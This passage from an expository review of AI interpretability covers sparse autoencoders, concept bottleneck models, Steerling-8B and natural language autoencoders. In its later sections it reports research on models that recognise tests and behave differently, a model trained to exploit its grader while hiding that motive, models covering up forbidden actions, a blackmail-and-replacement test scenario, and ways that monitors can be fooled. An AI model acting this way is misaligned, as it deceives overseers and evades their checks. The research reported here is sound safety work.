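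On seven image datasets, this model came within one or two percentage points of an ordinary network's accuracy, even with only 30 concepts for 200 classes. The embeddings help explain the accuracy, but they also build leakage into the model. The discovered concepts only partly matched human ones. De Santis and colleagues paired them with human labels and measured agreement with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.88 on the easiest digit task and 0.55 on birds, where self-explaining networks reached 0.41.

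Discovered concepts are harder to correct than those in a concept bottleneck model, because they come with no true value to insert. De Santis and colleagues therefore switched concepts on and off at random and found that accuracy fell. This is evidence that the model uses its concepts, but a radiologist could correct one only after working out what it represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

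Schrodi and colleagues describe many ways of discovering concepts in a trained network as versions of dictionary learning, which aims to write each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a shared dictionary. They did this for image classifiers and kept only the most relevant concepts for each image. On ImageNet, an average of 42 concepts affected each classification, compared with 4,238 in a model that used a list of concepts written by a language model.

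In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one such method, the sparse autoencoder, to deal with superposition in a language model. If a layer represents more concepts than it has units, the dictionary must have more directions than the layer has dimensions. A vector then has infinitely many possible decompositions, and choosing among them requires assuming that few concepts are active at once.

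Let **x** now be a vector of activations from one layer. The encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

The weights **w**ᵢ and the offset *b*ᵢ are learned, and replacing negative values with zero leaves most entries inactive. The decoder then adds up the active entries' directions **d**ᵢ and a constant vector **b**:

**x̂** = **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ

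Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The penalty includes the length of each direction, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by making activations small and directions long.

As an illustration, take a layer with four units and a dictionary of six entries, with **b** set to zero. A word in a French contract that forbids something produces the activations (4, 3, 2, 1), and the encoder finds three active entries:

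| Entry | Direction | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 5 | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
| French | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Negation | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Three other entries | (½, −½, −½, ½), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (4, 3, 2, 1) |

All four units were active and none stood for a single concept, but each of the three entries does. The reconstruction is exact and the penalty is 8λ. When λ is positive, a slightly inexact reconstruction has a lower total loss than the exact one. With this dictionary, the best activation for "negation" is 1 − λ/2, so it falls to 0.75 when λ is 0.5 and reaches zero when λ is 2. The autoencoder learns only the numbers, and people add names such as "negation" afterwards.

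Bricken and colleagues tried training the language model itself so that few units are active at once, but the units still mixed concepts. They explain the result with a model that has one on-off unit and must predict which of four equally likely words comes next, where each word follows from a different concept. If the unit responds to only one concept, the model predicts that word perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to two concepts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit because its loss is lower, even without superposition.

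### From 512 neurons to millions of dictionary entries

Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail. Some entries corresponded to clear categories such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and the researchers judged the typical entry interpretable.

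It was uncertain whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token (a word or part of a word). They found entries for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and security flaws in computer code. Many entries responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the dictionaries had been trained only on text.

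The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which may have left as much as a third unexplained. In the largest one, about 65% of entries stayed inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million active. The researchers also found entries related to deception and the pursuit of power, but warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent the concept of lying even if it doesn't lie.

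By 2026, researchers were using these dictionaries to investigate how models behave. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the company's researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model does something worrying and look for the important entries active in it. These entries may indicate a general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then monitor other transcripts for the same entries, or use the entries to trace how the model produced its answer. These uses don't establish whether the method works better than a simple probe.

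Such work is slow because even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of entry activations, many of them related to grammar or particular words. One experiment therefore averaged a model's activations over each whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test conversation, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9, when the answer is 88. The most active entries of an ordinary autoencoder related to numbers and arithmetic, while the autoencoder trained on averages had an entry for wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged entries as a full description of a turn in 77% of cases. But the averaged entries were enough to identify the right turn among ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary entries, which often capture specific phrases.

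### Giving a discovered concept a name

Most methods name a concept from the inputs that activate it most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the user a few such training examples, and Yeh and colleagues add the words that occur most often in the closest passages. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 texts that activate an entry most strongly, with the relevant words highlighted. A person or a language model then looks for what the examples have in common and writes a description.

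The strongest examples can make a concept look cleaner than it is. The top activations of the Golden Gate Bridge entry were almost all references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. To test descriptions across the whole range, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of each of four entries and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each text fitted the entry's description. It rated the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions. The researchers had chosen these four entries because they were easy to interpret, so the result is weak evidence about the average entry. The test also covered only texts where the entry was active, so it could not measure how often the concept occurred without activating the entry. Later work scores descriptions automatically, but researchers disagree about how far to trust those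 scores.

People can differ over a name even when they see the same examples. De Santis and colleagues asked 72 participants to name sets of images and to spot an image that did not belong. The participants gave more similar names to this model's concepts than to an earlier method's, and identified the odd image correctly up to 25 percentage points more often. Some of the model's concepts were still loose, such as one that seemed to cover long, slender objects.

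De Santis and colleagues suggest that AI models could take over naming the concepts, but expect them to do worse in fields the models know little about. Discovery is most useful in those fields. Even an expert may have no name for an unfamiliar pattern in a metamaterial.

### Splitting and absorption

The entries that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary may have one entry for mathematics, while a larger one may have separate entries for algebra and geometry, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting in Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, by training probes to recognise a word's first letter from a limited number of entries. In one autoencoder, a probe for the letter L did much better with two entries than with one, so the concept had split. One entry was enough for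 N. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders. Someone who wants to monitor a general concept may therefore have to find and combine several entries.

Absorption is harder to notice. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of an entry that seems to mean "starts with S" but stays inactive for "short", because a more specific entry for that word carries that information instead. The first entry's top examples would all start with S, so they would not reveal the exception, and a monitor relying on this entry would miss such cases. *A is for Absorption* reports that absorption becomes more common as dictionaries grow wider and sparser.

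The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" consists of 3 along the direction for "starts with S" and 4 along a perpendicular direction for the rest of the word's meaning. Two separate entries incur a penalty of (3 + 4)λ = 7λ. A single entry pointing along the combined direction rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so its penalty is 5λ. Jin and colleagues prove that the combined entry has the lower penalty in general for two such entries. Combining them also helps in autoencoders that limit the number of active entries instead of penalising their sum, since the combined entry counts as one instead of two.

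Their remedy is to calculate a penalty over many examples together. For pairs of entries with similar directions, they square each entry's activations, add them up over a batch, take the square root, and penalise the sum of the two results. Suppose the batch contains "short" and ten other words, each with an activation of 3 for "starts with S". The ordinary penalty is 37λ with separate entries and 35λ with absorption. The new measure is √99 + 4 ≈ 13.9 with separate entries and √90 + 5 ≈ 14.5 with absorption, so keeping "starts with S" active for every word now gives the lower penalty. In their tests, this reduced both splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse. The mathematical guarantee requires the general concept to be strong enough relative to the specific one, which was true of 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked.

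## The case for having AI models write the labels

Using AI models to label named concepts is a middle position between human labelling and discovery without labels. A language model proposes concepts for a task, and a model that handles both images and text marks which inputs contain them. Supporters argue that this makes named concepts affordable for tasks with thousands of classes or trillions of words. However, the labelling model's mistakes may become part of what a concept means inside the network, and a user who reads only the concept's name cannot see them.

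### Label-free concept bottlenecks

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary image classifiers into concept bottleneck models without concept labels from people. They relied on GPT-3, a language model, and on CLIP, a model that turns images and short texts into vectors that lie close together when the text fits the image. The method has four steps:

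1. GPT-3 lists features of every class. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) quotes one of the prompts: "List the most important features for recognizing {class}".
2. Filters shorten the long, noisy list. One of them removes concepts that CLIP does not find in the training images.
3. A new layer, with one unit per remaining concept, learns to read the classifier's activations. CLIP scores every training image for every concept, and training adjusts each unit until its activations rise and fall across the images as CLIP's scores do.
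4. A linear layer with few non-zero weights learns to predict the class from the concept units.

The name "label-free" is a little misleading, because CLIP's scores take the place of labels. If CLIP gives a high score for "webbed feet" to a photograph of a duck whose feet are under water, the unit learns to give it a high score too.

This approach took Oikarinen and colleagues only a few hours even on very large datasets, and they used it to build the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method in which GPT-3 writes factual sentences about each class. Across 11 datasets, their models were 11.7% more accurate than linear probes when each class had a single training example, probably because the sentences supply knowledge about the class that one photograph cannot. With more data, the two methods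 were about equally accurate.

Later, *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tries to reduce the dependence on CLIP, and *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) tries to arrange the concepts in levels. A more basic weakness is that GPT-3 proposes concepts without any input from the images or the network. For photographs of skin lesions, language models have suggested "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show.

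### Concepts taken from a trained network

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, reverse the order. They first find out what a trained network represents, and then have an AI model name and label it:

1. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary from the activations of a finished image classifier. The researchers discard entries that are almost never active.
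2. GPT-4.1, which accepts images as well as text, receives ten images that activate an entry strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the inactive images closely resemble the active ones, which brings out fine differences. GPT-4.1 then writes a short name, which must not be the name of a class.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, half of which activate the entry.
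4. A new concept layer learns from these marks, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the concepts.

The researchers trained new units for the bottleneck, rather than skipping the last two steps and using the dictionary entries directly, because an entry's name is only a hypothesis about what the entry responds to. Training a new unit on labels for "hooked beak" ties it to that name, even if the original entry responded to something else.

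To compare models fairly, they count how many concepts it takes, on average, to make up 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10 and the four largest add up to 9.6, so the count is four. A low count keeps explanations short. It also limits leakage, because a linear layer that draws on hundreds of concept units can piece the network's original activations back together. With the count held at five, the accuracies were:

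| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Mechanistic bottleneck | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

The label-free model averaged 71.1% accuracy on birds across limits of 5 to 30 concepts. Much of its accuracy therefore depends on using many concepts at once, which makes its explanations long and leakage more likely.

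Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts on ImageNet. The quality of the labels is harder to judge. On new bird photographs, the concept layer ranked an image that GPT-4.1 had marked as containing a concept above one without it about 90% of the time. The labels are therefore consistent enough to learn, but they could still be consistently wrong. Some concepts for ordinary moles had puzzling names about skin tone, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting on the surrounding skin. They concede that some leakage remains, since bottlenecks labelled with random words still do much better than chance.

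### Atlas: concept labels for a language model

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the largest case, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text with concept labels. All the figures come from the company. No group of people could label that much text, so Guide Labs built an automated pipeline called Atlas to do it.

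The company split a sample of 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. The language model Mistral Small 3.1 gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags for qualities such as topic, purpose and tone. For example, a passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game received the tags "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "technical". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

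An algorithm then grouped the distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would be in the same cluster. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster matched, and the company dropped about 17,000 clusters. The company's example of a rejected cluster contains "karrablast", "karol" and "kalendar", which share letters but no meaning. Mistral named the remaining clusters, and several rounds of merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Short fixed lists for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to AI alignment brought the total to 33,732. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts because the list reflects the sampled documents rather than what people wanted to monitor.

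To label the whole corpus, Guide Labs trained a much smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the chunks. The existing labels recorded only the concepts a chunk contained, not those it lacked. A passage about a rent dispute might be labelled for tenancy law but not for personal finance, although it concerns both. If training treated every missing label as an absence, it would penalise the annotator for correctly adding personal finance. The company therefore applied the ordinary classification loss only to the labels that were present. Under that loss alone, the annotator could succeed by predicting every concept for every chunk, so a second loss discourages overconfident predictions of unlabelled concepts. In its standard form, this second loss takes the error from treating all unlabelled examples as negative and subtracts an estimate of the part caused by unlabelled examples that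 are actually positive.

Missing labels also make the usual measures of accuracy unreliable, because these count a correct but unlabelled prediction as a mistake. Guide Labs instead had Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each predicted concept was present. The average was 2.9, compared with 3.5 for concepts derived directly from the tags. A rating of 3 means the concept is moderately present, and the company counted even a 2, for a weak or tangential connection, as a success. Mistral had also written the tags and the names, so it was partly rating its own output. People who rated samples of 50 chunks from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. The annotator then labelled 11 billion chunks.

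### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, and another language model may then approve the name. Guide Labs ran a study with people to test for this. For each concept *c*, it listed the words *w* with the highest lift:

lift(*w*, *c*) = P(*w* | *c*) ÷ P(*w*)

If "landlord" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about tenancy law and 0.002% of all words, its lift is 100.

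In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists for 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list they were given and rated how clearly the words formed one concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their 303 responses, a borderline one in 27%, and no coherent concept in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated how well several candidate names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name.

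| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| Another concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did better even though the people wrote theirs from the same word lists the raters used, while Mistral worked from tags. This is good evidence that a language model can name a cluster as well as a person can. It is weaker evidence about the labels in the corpus, because nobody in the study checked whether a particular passage contained the concept the annotator assigned to it. The sample also covered only a tiny part of the library, and Guide Labs recommends further checks for particular fields or concepts.

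### How Steerling-8B uses its concepts

An ordinary language model ends with a vector **h**, which it multiplies by a set of weights **W**ᵧ for each possible token *y* to obtain that token's score. Steerling-8B first rewrites the vector as a sum of three parts:

**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

The known part **k** is the sum of the directions of the 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by its activation, a number between 0 and 1. The part **u** is the same kind of sum for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The residual **ε** is whatever remains. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active at a time.

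Because the last step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

score(*y*) = **k** · **W**ᵧ + **u** · **W**ᵧ + **ε** · **W**ᵧ

Suppose a concept for tenancy law has an activation of 0.8, and its direction multiplied by the weights for "landlord" gives 2.5. The concept then adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the score of "landlord". If the discovered concepts add 0.9, the residual adds 0.5 and no other named concept contributes, the total score is 3.4.

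The labels say which concepts a chunk contains but not which tokens express them. Training therefore computes the probability that a concept occurs at least once in the chunk, from its activations *k*ₜ at each token:

*k*(chunk) = 1 − Π(1 − *k*ₜ)

Three tokens at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.84. The concept loss compares this value with the annotator's label, and here a missing label counts as an absence. A second loss trains the discovered concepts to reconstruct what the labelled ones miss, and a third penalises correlation between the two groups. Training also switches the residual off at random, so the model cannot rely on it completely.

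Guide Labs measures the result in four ways:

| Measure | What it tests | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether the model detects the labelled concepts in new text | 0.002 (lower is better) |
| Independence loss | Whether known and discovered concepts are uncorrelated | 1.55 (lower is better) |
| Concept contribution | The share of the output scores that comes from concepts and not from the residual | 0.876 |
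| Known concept alignment | Whether the tokens that a concept promotes fit its name, as rated by Mistral | 3.77 out of 5 |

In the example above, the concept contribution would be 2.9 ÷ 3.4, or 0.85. The measure combines known and discovered concepts, so a high value does not show that most of the contribution comes from the known ones. The concept loss is also hard to interpret, because the annotator assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a typical chunk. If the reported loss is an average over concepts, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would still have a loss of about 0.0023.

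Discovered concepts, like the entries of a sparse autoencoder, need names. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the tokens they promote most. One concept covers British spellings, and another covers the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence score computed from the model's own vectors, known concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45 and discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. Labels therefore seem to make concepts more coherent, although the two groups overlap.

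### What the concepts cost in capability

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept part, using the same data. For a given amount of computation, the models with concepts had a slightly higher loss, but the gap did not grow as computation increased. All four interpretability measures improved with more computation. The company concludes that larger models need not become harder to understand.

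These small models support a narrower conclusion than the company draws. Those with concepts varied about 30-fold in computation, and Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much as the largest of them. It has no counterpart without concepts, so the claim of a small fixed penalty at its size is an extrapolation. The extrapolation predicted a loss of 2.61, fairly close to the actual 2.72. However, the independence loss rose sharply in the final third of the main training run, as known and discovered concepts came to carry overlapping information. A further stage of training reduced it by 19%.

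The residual also matters for capability. When Guide Labs removed it from a smaller model, concept contribution rose to 1 by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 36% to 31%. The company kept the residual. Forcing everything through the concepts reduced accuracy, as it had with the bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' experiment, even though this model also had more than 100,000 unlabelled concepts.

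Guide Labs compared the finished model with six open models of similar size, all released between 2023 and early 2025. GSM8K, one of the seven benchmarks, consists of school math problems.

| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
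| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The six models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of that average despite using much less computation. It beats two of the three models that used about twice its computation, but only because of GSM8K, where a final training stage with extra mathematics raised its score from 14.0 to 44.4. Differences in training data affect all these comparisons, so the paired small models are better evidence of how much the concepts themselves lower performance.

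### Whether the concepts drive the output

The LessWrong forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that using a loss to align activations with labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce the expected signal while making its decisions through other computations.

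Guide Labs bases its reply on the fact that the output can be decomposed exactly. When a network predicts concepts beside its answer, those predictions may not affect the answer, but in Steerling-8B they are terms in the sum that produces the score. If tenancy law contributes 2.0 to the score of "landlord", setting its activation to zero and holding the other parts fixed lowers the score by exactly 2.0. In a company post, *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that this also lets users control the model by editing concepts directly.

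The reply rules out concepts with no effect, but exactness alone proves little, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The three parts would add up to **h** even if the concept directions were random. Guide Labs acknowledges that a decomposition with a dominant residual would be exact but uninformative in practice. Its case therefore depends on the concept contribution of 0.876 and on whether the names are right. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, where the decomposition would give the concept's effect correctly but under an incomplete name.

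The decomposition also covers only the last step of the computation. The earlier layers work as in any other language model, and the model calculates the concept activations from their output vector. Those layers may have led to "landlord" for reasons that the concept list does not show. Guide Labs does not claim that the whole model is understandable.

Adding a concept's direction to the earlier layers is a harder test, because the rest of the network has to respond to it. Near the end of the main training run, this often failed for less frequent concepts. Roughly one third never became active, however strongly Guide Labs added their directions. The company then trained the model to activate an added concept and to favour words typical of it. An AI judge's average rating of how strongly the text expressed the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The model is now easier to steer,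 but because it was trained to respond this way, the improvement is weak evidence that the same concepts drive its output when nobody intervenes.

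## The case for reading only what is needed

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 33,732 named concepts, but someone checking a language model for dangerous behaviour may care about only a few properties, such as whether it is lying or has recognised that it is being tested. Some researchers therefore doubt that separating every concept is worth the effort. They point out that networks work well even when their units don't each represent a single concept, and they would judge a method by its results on practical tasks, even if most of the network stays entangled.

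### Whether a network needs selective units

An early version of this argument concerns class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of input, such as airplanes, than to the others. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos (2020) tested whether image classifiers need highly selective units by adding a term to the training loss that lowered or raised selectivity. Lowering selectivity left accuracy about the same or improved it, while raising selectivity reduced accuracy. Freiesleben also cites their complaint that research on concepts in networks relies more on intuition than on testable hypotheses.

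These experiments show what a network needs, but people may need separate concepts even if the network doesn't. Separating concepts also doesn't always reduce accuracy much, since concept whitening barely changed it.

Single neurons in language models may be more useful than researchers had assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by the text that activates them and by their effect on the output, without training anything new. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A user who needs one detector therefore does not need a large dictionary of concepts, but labels for that property still tend to improve accuracy.

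### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and measures progress using a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for that problem.

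Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it then chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers counteracted this evaluation awareness with a steering vector, which they derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In its basic form, the method takes a layer's activations for a prompt with the property, **h**₁, and for a similar prompt without it, **h**₂, and changes the activations **h** during a test:

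**v** = **h**₁ − **h**₂

**h**′ = **h** − α**v**

The number α sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did not provide a better direction, and nobody had to separate the model's other concepts. However, Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether such a change in behavior comes from suppressing evaluation awareness or from a side effect. Even this approach therefore needs one direction that is reasonably free of other concepts.

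The team changed course partly because models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, and partly because its work on sparse autoencoders had been disappointing. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with few active entries. The remaining error showed no sign of disappearing, and the team could not say how small it had to be for any given purpose. The team learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on dictionary entries would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false. It still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things researchers did not expect. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset of examples and first trying simple methods such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning.

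Nanda and colleagues also saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for the most capable systems. The later Steerling-8B is only a partial answer, because its developers extrapolated the cost of its concepts from much smaller models. Success on proxy tasks can also mislead, since a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could pass a test and still miss strategic deception. Nanda and colleagues do not want work on complete understanding to stop, but they would judge it by practical results too.

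A year later, Anthropic made a similar change. Its interpretability team had long tried to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

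According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this in production. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

To train a probe or compute a steering vector, researchers must decide in advance which property they want. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by describing an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the language model they wanted to study:

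1. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector **h** in the place where the model would normally receive a word. It writes an explanation *z* of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced **h**. It reads the explanation, without seeing **h**, and computes a vector **ĥ**.
3. The reward for the explanation is −‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², which is highest when the two vectors match. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations with high rewards, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor's predictions.

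For example, suppose **h** is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbalizer writes two candidate explanations. The reconstructor computes (0.8, 0.6) from the first, for a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and (0, 1) from the second, for an error of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. Training makes the first explanation more likely, but the calculation never checks whether either explanation is true.

The reward does not require readable English either. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to this style. The method needs no concept list or labels, but it starts from an AI model's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that these introduce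 unknown biases.

They report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A system that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone bring the score to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8.

### What the explanations have revealed

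The method has helped researchers find causes they had not thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker long before the first Russian word, although little in the question suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect and then find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

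Researchers can also edit an explanation to test it. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

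A larger application is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and had the chance to blackmail him. It declined without mentioning a test, but an explanation included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers count a transcript if any of 50 sampled explanations refers to a test, so the percentages can be compared but do not measure how strongly the model suspects one.

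Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The measure generally moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an activation representing something else, such as how artificial the prompt looks, would respond in the same way. The experiments show that the explanations track a difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that this difference is a belief.

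In another experiment, an AI auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded it, while hiding this motive. With natural language autoencoders, the auditor identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Most attempts still failed, and the result depended on choosing the right layer, because explanations from a later layer mentioned the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

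### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

The explanations often contain false claims. One for the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring words. The researchers advise using the explanations to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other methods. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the text, which people can check by reading it.

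Šekrst and Geld trace the problem to the reward, which can establish that a text identifies an activation but not that it describes the activation correctly. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. The claim about softening bad news could then be false or missing without lowering the score.

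Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this difference on a publicly released autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned the candidate explanations into vectors, and the explanation whose vector was closest in direction to the real activation was selected. The original explanation was selected in all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. Another model then fluently rewrote the original explanations to include false claims, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". Compared with these rewrites, the original was selected only 56–64% of the time, depending on how many claims were false. With one false claim the figure was 60%, with a 95% interval of 47–73%, which includes chance.

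The geometry explains why the judge did so badly. The reconstruction was about 22 degrees away from the real activation, and changing one word moved it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. Treating the angles as sides of a right triangle gives a new error of √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees. The increase of 0.06 degrees matches the average that Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so rewording a description affected the error more than making one of its claims false.

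The experiment covers one autoencoder, and its false claims concern only the conversation, not the model's plans or intentions. It also treats the original explanations as true. Such explanations often contain errors, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. On the other hand, the judge had the advantage of being able to compare each account with the activation itself, which no human monitor can do.

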